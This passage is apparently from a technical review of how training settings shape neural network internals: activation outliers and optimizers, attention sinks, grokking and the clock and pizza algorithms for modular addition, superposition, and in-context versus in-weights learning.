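The ratio of the largest value to the median can rise while the largest value shrinks, as long as the median shrinks faster. To use invented numbers, if the largest value falls from 50 to 40 and the median falls from 0.25 to 0.1, the ratio rises from 200 to 400. This happened in one layer of the 51-million-parameter model, where the massive activation peaked near update 20,000 and then shrank, while the ratio climbed throughout training to about 400.

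Two studies of the same network can therefore seem to conflict if one reports the ratio and the other reports the peak. When Sun and colleagues doubled the training data to 200 billion tokens, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848, but we can't tell from the peak alone whether it stood out less from the rest.

### How much depends on the optimizer

Adam divides the update for each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. This treats every coordinate separately and may encourage large values to collect in individual channels. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, tested this with SOAP, an optimizer that applies Adam's rule after rotating the coordinates. They measured outliers by the kurtosis

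mean(s⁴) / (mean(s²))²

where s is the typical magnitude of each channel over many inputs. The result is 1 if all channels are equally large. If one of 768 channels is a hundred times larger than the others, it is about 660.

They also designed an "outlier protected" block, which removes the usual normalisation, shrinks each block's contribution to the residual stream and normalises only queries and keys. For models with 125 million parameters, trained without dropout at a learning rate of 0.001, the results were:

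| Block and optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity before compression | Perplexity at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm, Adam | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Pre-norm, SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.4 |
| Protected, Adam | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.6 |
| Protected, SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.9 |

Compression failed badly only when a model used both pre-norm and Adam, and changing either one avoided most of the damage. The failure also occurred in a model about fifty times smaller than the supposed threshold of 6.7 billion parameters, which suggests that size is not the main cause.

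Lower learning rates reduced outliers in He and colleagues' experiments, but the evidence on dropout is mixed. Removing dropout raised kurtosis in the pre-norm model from 25.6 to 46.7, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues had found that more dropout makes compression worse. The two experiments differ in size, data and compression method, so they don't establish a general rule. An earlier design for gated attention had a kurtosis of 4.5 with dropout but 28.8 without it, so whether a gate prevents outliers can evidently depend on the rest of the training recipe.

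Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, took this approach much further. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens using Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis shifted so that a normal distribution scores zero) was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. After compression to 4 bits, the model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, while a model trained with Adam averaged 26.5.

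But Park and colleagues had also changed the normalisation and added a learned projection to the embeddings. As *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out, the optimizer's own contribution still has to be separated from these changes. Muon probably helps reduce outliers, since it had the lowest max-to-median ratio of all the optimizers compared in *Beyond Outliers* (2025), but it doesn't always prevent them. *S2D* (2026) reports large outliers with both Muon and AdamW, the usual version of Adam, in one layer of an image-processing model.

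### What sinks might be for

The retraining results show what makes sinks more or less common, but explaining why networks learn them is harder. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a widely discussed explanation is that attention shares must add up to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to puts its attention on a token that contributes little, where it does no harm.

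The same attention pattern could serve different purposes. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), which studies image models, distinguishes heads whose sink passes on almost nothing from heads whose sink sends the same useful update to many positions. The two kinds look the same in an attention map, so researchers have to check what each head outputs.

Sinks mostly disappear once a gate can switch a head off, which fits the first explanation well. It also fits another proposal, that sinks stop the vectors of different tokens from blending together over many layers, because a closed gate prevents that blending too. The gating experiments therefore don't distinguish between the two explanations.

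Sun and colleagues favour a third role, in which sinks let a head ignore distant tokens and concentrate on nearby ones. They point out that sinks disappear in models trained only on predictions with long contexts. But that change also removed all practice at predicting text near the start of a sequence, so the evidence is only suggestive.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that standard attention must form sinks on tasks that call for a response only after a particular trigger. Such a proof applies only to those tasks and that type of attention, so it doesn't conflict with the low sink ratios of gated models.

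Sinks can form without spikes, so the spikes need a separate explanation. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) proposes that spikes control scale. Normalisation divides by the length of the whole vector, so one huge value shrinks all the others. The paper adds an explicit gate to the normalisation step to do this instead. In 24-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models with the gate, 4-bit compression reduced performance by 1.23 points on average, compared with 2.76 for an alternative that rescales the vector before normalisation.

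McClendon and colleagues also tested whether spikes protect the network during training. Many later positions attend to the sink, so gradients from all of them accumulate there, and normalisation reduces those gradients in proportion to the size of the sink's vector. When they removed large channels one at a time, the gradient rose about as much as the vector's overall size fell. This supports the proposed effect, but the effect depends on the size of the whole vector, with no special role for the largest channel.

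### What size still explains

Size matters in some of these experiments. McClendon and colleagues found that the max-to-median ratio at the sink increases with size across Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Token count and learning rate probably don't explain the trend, because the models all trained on the same number of tokens and the larger models' lower learning rates would probably make outliers smaller.

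Other properties that tend to change with size may explain part of its apparent effect. Large models often have larger attention heads, and Sun and colleagues found that larger heads increased both spikes and sinks with the rest of the setup unchanged. Longer training also has an effect at a fixed size. In Pythia-410M, the largest gap between one channel and the next in the ranking grew from a factor of about 1 to about 17 during training.

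The effect of size also seems to depend on the design. He et al. trained two models with 7 billion parameters, just above the old threshold. The pre-norm model's average kurtosis passed 600, while the model with protected blocks stayed below 10 at nearly the same loss. But both runs covered only 6 billion tokens, and in a 1.2-billion-parameter model the protected blocks' kurtosis usually rose slowly throughout training.

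## Which algorithm a small network learns for modular addition

Training settings can affect both how large a network's activations grow and how the network solves a task. Researchers have studied the second effect most closely in modular addition, where the answer to a + b is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p. On a clock face p is 12, so 8 + 6 = 2. There are only p² possible questions, so a researcher can test a network on all of them, and the networks are small enough to retrain hundreds of times.

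### Fitting first and generalising later

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. The network soon got every training example right, but its accuracy on the other sums stayed low until about 10,000 passes over the training data, then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

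The finished network represents numbers with a few periodic waves. To see how much an earlier checkpoint relied on them, Nanda and colleagues removed those waves from its outputs and measured the loss on the training examples. They found three phases:

- **Memorisation, up to pass 1,400.** The network fits the training examples without using the waves.
- **Circuit formation, passes 1,400 to 9,400.** Removing the waves does more and more damage, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly change.
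- **Cleanup, passes 9,400 to 14,000.** Weight decay removes what the network had memorised, and the test loss suddenly drops.

The network had therefore been developing the general method for thousands of passes before it showed in test accuracy. Memorisation ended at around pass 1,400 in all five seeds, but the timing of the later phases varied.

### What decides whether a network groks

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, sorted training runs into four outcomes, counting 90% accuracy within 100,000 updates as success:

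| Outcome | Fits the training examples | Generalises |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes, less than 1,000 updates later |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes, but later than that |
| Memorisation | Yes | No |
| Confusion | No | No |

Liu and colleagues then drew phase diagrams, which show the outcome at each combination of settings. Their toy model learns a vector for every number, adds the two input vectors and passes the result to a small network, the decoder. When the decoder learned much faster than the vectors, the model memorised. When the decoder was extremely slow, the model generalised late. The best results came when the vectors learned faster than the decoder, but not by too much. A fast decoder with very strong weight decay ended in confusion. Grokking lay between comprehension and memorisation, so they regard it as a symptom of badly chosen hyperparameters. In a transformer, enough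 dropout removed the delay in generalisation.

The clearest sweep of weight decay is in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026). In it, two-layer transformers learned addition and multiplication together, with p = 97, half of the sums used for training and three seeds per setting.

| Weight decay | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates until addition generalised | 13,300 | 16,300 | 28,500 | 45,200 | 98,000 | never |

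"Never" here means not within the training budget, which was at most 250,000 updates. Between 0.1 and 0.5, the time to generalise is roughly inversely proportional to the decay. With learning rate η and decay λ, weight decay alone shrinks a weight by a factor of e (about 2.7) in 1/(ηλ) updates. At Xu's learning rate of 0.001, that is 10,000 updates for a decay of 0.1 and 2,000 for 0.5. Generalisation took eight to ten times as long as this in each case, which suggests that its speed depends mainly on how fast the weights shrink. At a decay of 1.0 it took 13 times as long, so something else had started to limit the speed.

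Nanda and colleagues also write that stronger weight decay speeds up grokking, but the figures they list show the opposite: about 3,000 passes at a decay of 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 at 1.0, and 20,000 at 3.0. They probably swapped the first and last figures, since their caption for the loss curves and Xu's sweep both match their text. Their networks did not grok without regularisation. Dropout could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not.

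The scale of the initial weights should matter for a related reason. If weights start at k times their usual size, decay alone needs another (ln k)/(ηλ) updates to shrink them to the usual size. For weights eight times the usual size, that is about 2,100 updates at a decay of 1.0 and 21,000 at 0.1. This is a rough estimate because it ignores the effect of the gradients. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark later produced grokking on other kinds of data, including images, by starting from enlarged weights.

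The share of sums used for training can also determine whether and when a network generalises. At p = 113, Nanda and colleagues saw no generalisation within 40,000 passes when they trained on 10% or 20% of the sums, grokking at 30% to 50%, and generalisation without delay at 60% or more. At p = 401, 10% was too little and 20% was enough to generalise immediately. The percentage and the number of examples needed both differed between the two values of p. The 10% that was too little at p = 401 is about 16,000 examples, four times as many as were enough at p = 113.

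Liu and colleagues explain why there is a threshold. Suppose their toy model has learned that 6 + 8 = 14, and its vectors for 5 and 9 add up to the same total as those for 6 and 8. The decoder then receives the same input for 5 + 9, so it also outputs 14. Each pair of training sums with the same answer pushes the vectors towards such an arrangement, but with too few pairs, many other arrangements fit equally well. For ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicts a threshold at about 40% of the sums, and results from trained networks matched this.

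### The clock: adding angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out how their network adds. It places each number on a circle, at the point

(cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p

where the whole number k, the frequency, sets how far apart consecutive numbers are. The network then combines the two points using

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

which gives the point for the sum. Finally, it scores every possible answer c by

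cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc = cos w(a + b − c)

This is largest, at 1, when c is the right answer. Later papers call this algorithm the clock.

An example is 8 + 6 on a clock face, where k is 1 and each number is 30° further round than the last. The number 8 is at 240°, or (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, or (−1, 0). The formulas give (0.5, 0.87), which is the point at 60°, so the answer is 2.

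One circle is rarely enough in practice. With p = 113 and k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. At k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing these five made its predictions worse than guessing, while removing all the other frequencies cut the loss by 70%. Networks trained with other random seeds used the same method with different frequencies.

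### The pizza: averaging and doubling

The clock has to multiply values from the two inputs. Attention can do this, because a head multiplies the vectors it copies by shares of attention that also depend on the input. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked what happens if the shares are fixed. They found networks that use the midpoint of the two points instead:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

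The midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle, at half the angle of the sum. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line, but not always on the same side of the centre. Doubling the midpoint's angle removes this difference, because angles 180° apart become the same when doubled. The algorithm gets its name from the regions for the different answers, which look like pizza slices.

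Doubling an angle doesn't require multiplying the inputs, because

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

and a feed-forward layer can easily compute absolute values. For 8 + 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), at an angle of 210°. Subtracting the absolute values gives 0.32 for the first coordinate of the doubled point. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives 0.61 for the second. The point (0.32, 0.61) is at about 63°, and the nearest number on the clock face is 2, at 60°.

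The score for an answer c is now approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the clock's score doesn't have it. These four sums all have the answer 2 on a clock face:

| Sum | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

On a clock face, 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and gives no information about the answer. When the modulus p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are close to it. A pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that it can use one circle to add pairs that are nearly opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of such a network, it answered 32.8% of sums correctly. With three circles it answered 91.4% correctly, while a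 clock network with three circles answered all of them correctly.

### Changing width and attention strength

To find out what decides between the two algorithms, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with p = 59 and replaced each attention matrix M with

αM + (1 − α)J

where J is a matrix of ones. At α = 1 the network has normal attention, and at α = 0 every token gets the same weight. They classified the trained networks with two measures:

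- **Gradient symmetricity** is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of a logit with respect to the two input vectors. A pizza depends only on the total of the two vectors, so the gradients match. In a clock, the gradient for one input depends on the other. Their example networks scored 99% for the pizza and 33% for the clock.
- **Distance irrelevance** compares the spread of the correct answers' logits among sums with the same a − b to the spread among all sums. It is low if a − b largely determines the logit, as in a pizza. The two examples scored 0.17 and 0.85.

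Networks with weak attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm, and those with strong attention mostly learned the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the boundary was at stronger attention (a higher α). Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the feed-forward layer more capable but helps attention less, since each attention weight is still a single number. At a width of 1,024, they found a network that learned the pizza algorithm even with normal attention, though only after several tries.

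This account leaves out most of the networks. Only 34% of the accurate one-layer networks arranged their numbers in clear circles, and Zhong and colleagues excluded the others from their main diagrams. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. How those networks add is largely unexplained.

### Are they really two algorithms?

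McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks, pizzas and plain feed-forward networks all use the same abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a few remainders can identify a number. For example, if a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, the neurons of each frequency raise the scores of a regularly spaced set of answers, and only the right answer is in the set for every frequency. The resemblance to the theorem is approximate, because the frequencies usually don't divide p and the sets don't have sharp boundaries.

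This plan predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If frequencies are random and equally strong, the paper's formula gives five for p = 59 and nine for a p 100 times larger to have a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every other by more than a tenth of its own score. In trained networks of all three kinds, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of p. McCracken and colleagues also replaced first-layer neurons with simple sums of one wave in a and one in b, and the networks usually stayed accurate.

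In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues went further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, arguing that the clock does not occur naturally. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and examined the shape that each group's inputs trace out over all possible sums. Under both learnable and uniform attention, this shape was nearly always the flat disc expected from the pizza rather than a pure clock's circle. One of the clock networks that Zhong and colleagues had released also produced a disc. A feed-forward network that received the two number vectors side by side, instead of added together, produced a torus (the surface of a ring), which projects onto the disc.

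This is good evidence that the first layers of the two kinds of transformer are more alike than the names suggest, but it doesn't show that the networks compute in the same way. In Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' results, gradient symmetricity still clearly separates learnable from uniform attention, although individual networks overlap. They also report that some neurons under learnable attention carry a product of the two inputs, so attention does some of the multiplying that the clock requires. They trained with much weaker weight decay than Zhong and colleagues, and on 90% of the sums instead of 80%. These differences may have changed how often clocks appear.

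Much of the disagreement is about what the word "algorithm" covers. Zhong and colleagues apply it to what the network does with one circle, while McCracken and colleagues apply it to the strategy of the whole network. The comparison between learnable and uniform attention comes out differently at each level of description:

| Level | What has to match | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The answers | Same |
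| Overall plan | Several frequencies whose scores add up | Same |
| Shape of the first layer's inputs | A disc | Nearly the same |
| Operation on the two inputs | Multiplication or absolute values | Different in degree |
| Weights | The particular frequencies | Different even between seeds |

The right level of description depends on what a researcher wants to predict. The overall plan is enough to estimate how many frequencies a larger p will need. Predicting which sums will fail when someone removes all but one circle requires treating clock and pizza as different algorithms, because a pizza fails on numbers nearly opposite each other on the circle and a clock doesn't.

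### What carries over to language models

Grokking probably matters little for most of pretraining, because it requires the network to see the same examples many times. Nanda and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to continue repeated sequences. When every batch was new, training and test loss dropped suddenly together as induction heads formed. When they limited the network to 512 examples, it memorised them first and generalised later. Language models see most of their pretraining text no more than a few times, so we should expect sudden learning but not a long delay between memorising and generalising. Fine-tuning for many passes over a small dataset is closer to the conditions for grokking.

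The numerical thresholds are unlikely to apply to language models either. These networks trained for thousands of passes over the training data, often with a weight decay of 1 or 2, whereas language models commonly use 0.1.

Tracking a circuit before it affects behaviour is more promising, but Nanda and colleagues had to reverse-engineer the trained network before they knew which waves to track, and they could not predict when generalisation would come. For a language model, someone would have to find the circuit in one training run, and could track it in the next only if the same circuit formed again.

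## How data and width shape internal representations

A network that does modular addition needs to represent only a few waves, but a language model can use far more properties of its input than any of its layers has dimensions. Interpretability researchers call these properties, such as being in French or mentioning a dog, features. A layer with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles, but it can hold more than 512 features if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

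### A dimension of its own, a shared one or none

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze n features through m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the feature values, and each column of W is the direction of one feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is

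L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs.

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first term falls when the network represents a feature, and the second rises when two directions overlap. A network without the ReLU never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions. With the ReLU, two features can point in opposite directions without interfering as long as only one is active, because the ReLU sets the unwanted negative output to zero.

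In one experiment, the networks had 5 dimensions in which to represent 20 features, and each feature was 30% less important than the one before. When every feature was always active, the five most important each got their own dimension and the network dropped the other 15. As the features became sparser, less important ones began to share dimensions in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and at high sparsity even the most important features shared dimensions.

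### Two features in one dimension

With two features and one dimension, the network can keep one feature and drop the other, or store both in opposite directions. If it stores both, with W = [1, −1] and no bias, then h = x₁ − x₂. It reproduces the inputs (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6) exactly, but for (0.6, 0.5) it outputs (0.1, 0), so both features are wrong by 0.5.

Suppose the features are equally important and each is active with probability p = 1 − S. The best guess for a dropped feature is its average, p/2, which leaves a loss equal to its variance:

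loss from dropping one = p/3 − p²/4

Sharing fails only when both features are active, which has probability p². Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose average square is 1/6, so

loss from sharing = 2 × p²/6 = p²/3

| Probability that a feature is active | Drop one | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.098 | 0.270 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Sharing is better when p is below 4/7. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, sharing is better only when p is below 0.16, because it also damages the more important feature.

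Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and relative importance. The networks switched abruptly between dropping the second feature, having both features share the dimension, and giving the dimension to the second feature alone. These switches happened close to where the calculated losses for the three outcomes cross.

Recovering features from superposition depends on the ReLU as much as on sparsity. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that a ReLU decoder recovers two features in superposition almost perfectly as they become very sparse, while the best linear decoder still leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained. A linear probe can therefore miss much of what a network stores in superposition.

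### More width, more features

When Elhage and colleagues made all the features equal and far more numerous than the dimensions, doubling the width doubled the number of features the network learned. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same toy model as width keeps growing. The network represents only some features until the width passes a critical value. It then represents all of them, and the loss falls in inverse proportion to the width. With large numbers of features and dimensions, this transition is continuous, unlike the abrupt switches in the two-feature network.

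*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) connects the toy model to language models. If the number of features a network represents only slightly exceeds its width, loss follows a power law in width only when the feature frequencies also follow a power law. If the network represents many more features than its width, with overlaps, loss is inversely proportional to width for almost any set of frequencies. The paper finds that language models fall in the second case. Shi and colleagues give a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for language models, close to the predicted 1.

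This supports the theory, but only indirectly. Wider language models usually have more layers too, so comparing existing models doesn't isolate the effect of width, and a curve of loss against width can't show which features a model stores. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers estimate them, often with sparse autoencoders. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features isn't proof of superposition either, because rotating features that don't overlap also produces such neurons.

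### Remembering a label or reading it from the context

How often a feature appears in the data affects whether a network stores it. Frequencies in the data can also determine whether the network stores an answer in its weights or works it out from context each time.

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained 12-layer transformers on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight images with their labels, then a ninth image for the network to label. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels (in-weights learning). In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could instead copy its label from the sequence (in-context learning).

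Two tests distinguished the strategies. One used new characters with randomly assigned labels, so the model could do better than the 50% accuracy of guessing only by using the context. The other used familiar characters that did not appear in the context, so the model had to rely on memory.

A larger share of bursty sequences produced more in-context learning and less memorisation, much as repeated word pairs in natural text make induction heads more likely to form. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by adding rotated and flipped images, had the same effect, because each character became rarer and its label harder to memorise. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many rare characters. It also grew stronger when characters had several possible labels or when images of the same character varied more.

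In these experiments, networks learned one strategy at the expense of the other. Chan and colleagues got both in one network by making the frequencies uneven:

frequency of a character ∝ 1 / rank^α

Of 12,800 characters, the ten most common make up about 0.1% of the data when the frequency exponent α is 0, 29% when it is 1 and 94% when it is 2. At α = 0 the networks learned only from context. At α = 1 they memorised the common characters and still learned from context, and at higher values they lost the ability to learn from context. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent close to 1, but Chan and colleagues call the match a coincidence and expect the best value to depend on the training setup.

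Architecture also mattered. Recurrent networks with the same number of layers and parameters as the transformers never did better than chance on the in-context test, even after an extensive search over hyperparameters. All of these results are about behaviour, so they don't show which circuits the transformers used.

### In-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 updates. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment for up to 50 million updates, using only bursty training sequences. In-context accuracy peaked and then declined, while memorisation slowly increased and the training loss kept falling. The network lost its ability to learn in context even though copying from the context would have solved every training example.

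Depth had no consistent effect on in-context learning, and an 18-layer network reached a lower peak than a 12-layer one. Data had a clearer effect. Singh and colleagues compared two datasets of 256,000 images each, one with 12,800 characters and the other with 1,600. In-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly with 12,800 characters. Making the character frequencies uneven with α = 1 delayed both the peak and the decline, while at α = 2 in-context learning never appeared.

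A penalty on the size of the weights reduced the decline and at some strengths seemed to prevent it. Weight decay also helps with the reverse change, grokking, in which a network moves from memorising to a general method.

These results come from two seeds per setting, which behaved alike. They don't imply that language models will lose in-context learning with longer training. Over a full run of 50 million updates, each of the standard dataset's 32,000 images appears as the ninth item more than 1,500 times on average, far more often than most text appears during a language model's training.

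### Four strategies for Markov chains

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (April 2026), Gibson, Cui and Reddy traced the circuits behind a similar choice. They used Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. They fixed a set of K chains before training, drew every training sequence from one of them, and varied K. The networks had a width of 64 and two layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block.

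A network can predict the next state from statistics of the sequence alone, which also works for chains it has never seen. If it counts what followed earlier occurrences of the current state, the best estimate is

(times this state followed + 1) / (earlier occurrences of the current state + 10)

If the current state occurred 20 times and state B followed 8 times, the probability of B is 9/30, or 0.3. Alternatively, the network can recognise which of the K chains it is reading and recall that chain's table. This takes a shorter sequence but works only for the training chains. Both approaches can use counts of single states or of adjacent pairs, which gives four strategies:

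| Strategy | Main circuit |
|---|---|
| Count states | The first attention layer averages over the sequence, and a feed-forward layer turns the average into a prediction. The current state has almost no effect. |
| Count pairs | An induction circuit: the first attention layer attends to the previous state, and the second acts as an induction head. |
| Recognise the chain from states | The first attention layer averages over the sequence. The feed-forward layers combine this with the current state to recall the table. |
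| Recognise the chain from pairs | The first attention and feed-forward layers encode each adjacent pair. The second attention layer averages the pairs into a "task vector", and the second feed-forward layer uses it to recall the table. |

All the networks began by counting states. What they did next depended on K:

| Number of chains | Strategies after counting states |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Recognise the chain from states, then gradually from pairs |
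| About 94 to 7,000 | Abruptly switch to counting pairs, and later recognise the chain from pairs |
| Above about 7,000 | Switch to counting pairs and stay there |

Between the thresholds, a network first learns a method that works for new chains and then replaces it with memorisation, as in Singh and colleagues' experiments.

In one-layer networks, both strategies based on pairs disappear because, like ordinary induction, they need two attention layers, one to collect the pairs and one to match or average them. A one-layer network can still count states or recognise a chain from them. All four strategies persisted under the other variations of architecture and data that Gibson and colleagues tried.

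Causal interventions provide evidence that the networks use these circuits. Gibson and colleagues mean-ablated one connection at a time and kept the connections that mattered, and the resulting circuits preserved much of the networks' performance. When they moved a task vector from a sequence produced by chain B into one produced by chain A, the network predicted according to chain B. With 64 and 128 chains, moving the task vector still worked, but the memorising networks needed many more connections than the simple circuit has.

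### Why there are two thresholds

The lower threshold comes from competition between a circuit that memorises chains and one that counts pairs. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, while the pair-counting circuit forms after about the same number of updates however many there are. Whichever circuit improves predictions first gets most of the later gradient, which holds back the other. In 64 training runs with 94 chains and different random seeds, some networks formed the pair-counting circuit early and others hadn't formed it after 50,000 updates, with few in between.

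Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how fast the network learned each circuit. When they slowed the learning of the pair-counting circuit without changing the architecture, the threshold roughly doubled. When they made memorisation easier by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. This is strong evidence for a race, because the first test did not change how many chains a network could store.

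The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. The time between learning to count pairs and starting to memorise grew roughly as

1 / (7,000 − K)²

By this formula, a network with 4,000 chains takes four times as long to start memorising as one with 1,000. The figure of 7,000 comes from fitting the formula. A second method, based on the share of chains memorised, gave about 5,000.

Width affects the threshold. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, the threshold grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, up to about 100 dimensions, which is enough to hold all the transition probabilities of a ten-state chain. Removing one hidden layer from the part that processes the task vector cut the threshold by a factor of ten. Adding a layer to the part that encodes pairs made little difference, so the difficulty lies in turning a task vector into the right probabilities.

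Gibson and colleagues also derived how long the pair-counting circuit takes to form in a simplified transformer that predicts only the last state. The time is proportional to N / log N for sequences of N states, so the circuit takes about 3.2 times as long to form with 1,024 states as with 256. Under Muşat and colleagues' square law for induction heads, it would take 16 times as long. The difference is probably because a longer Markov sequence also contains more occurrences of the current state to learn from. The formula did not fully hold for more advanced optimizers and ways of encoding position.

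### Beliefs about a hidden state

In some artificial tasks, researchers know in advance what an ideal internal representation would contain. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) used a hidden Markov model that moves between three states, which the network never sees, and produces the letters A, B and C. An ideal predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates all three after every letter. The three probabilities add to one, so each set is a point in a triangle, and the points for many sequences form a fractal pattern. Earlier work had found this pattern in the activations of trained transformers.

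Farrugia-Roberts varied only the number of updates, keeping the network at about 142,000 parameters. Every batch contained new sequences, so more updates also meant more data. A linear probe estimated each of the three probabilities from a weighted sum of the final layer's activations.

Across 16 seeds and 10 million updates, the probe's error fell roughly as a power law. The network's excess loss over an ideal predictor fell similarly, and the fractal became sharper. But in a single run of 100 million updates, the probe's error eventually rose and then began to level off.

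One explanation is that a network of this size can't represent the ideal probabilities exactly, and instead moves towards a slightly different arrangement. For example, if the ideal is at 0.1 on a line and the network moves from 1 towards 0, its error falls to zero as it passes 0.1 and then rises to 0.1. Farrugia-Roberts used this idea to predict the levelling-off before it appeared, though a simple version of the idea did not match the actual numbers.

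The probe's error and the prediction loss fell together, but the study did not test whether the network uses the representation, for example by changing the encoded probabilities and checking whether the next-letter predictions change to match. It also did not establish whether a wider network would represent the probabilities more accurately.

### Do different tasks produce the same map?

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, varied the tasks instead. The seven kinds of task were questions about cities, such as the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, or whether two line segments cross. The answers came from a flat map of 5,075 real cities, but the six-layer transformers were trained only on random city numbers and the answers.

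Linear probes could recover the cities' coordinates from networks trained on any single task except crossing, which no network learned when trained on it alone. But the representations differed considerably between tasks. When Park plotted them along their directions of greatest variation, the distance task produced thread-like shapes, the angle task a two-dimensional surface, and the compass-direction task separate clusters. A successful probe therefore shows that the coordinates are present, but not how the network arranges the cities.

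To compare whole representations, Park used centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, this method makes a table of how similar the vectors for every pair of cities are, centres it, and then compares the tables:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Here K and L are the two tables, and ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The result is 1 if the tables are proportional, and rotating or uniformly rescaling a network's vectors doesn't change it.

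For networks trained on one task each, the similarity in layer 5 was as low as 0.48, excluding the crossing task, which networks failed to learn on its own. For networks trained on two tasks, it was above 0.84 for every pair of task combinations, including pairs with no task in common. Adding a third task increased similarity little in the later layers. Runs that differed only in seed also became more alike, and networks learned the crossing task when Park paired it with any other task.

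Park credits the variety of tasks, but the number of distinct examples also changed. Every network trained on 42 million examples, counting repeats, but each task had 1 million distinct ones, so a two-task network saw twice as many distinct examples as a single-task network. Training a single-task network on 2 million distinct examples would separate the two explanations. The different layouts of the single-task networks still suggest that variety matters.

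### Adding cities by fine-tuning

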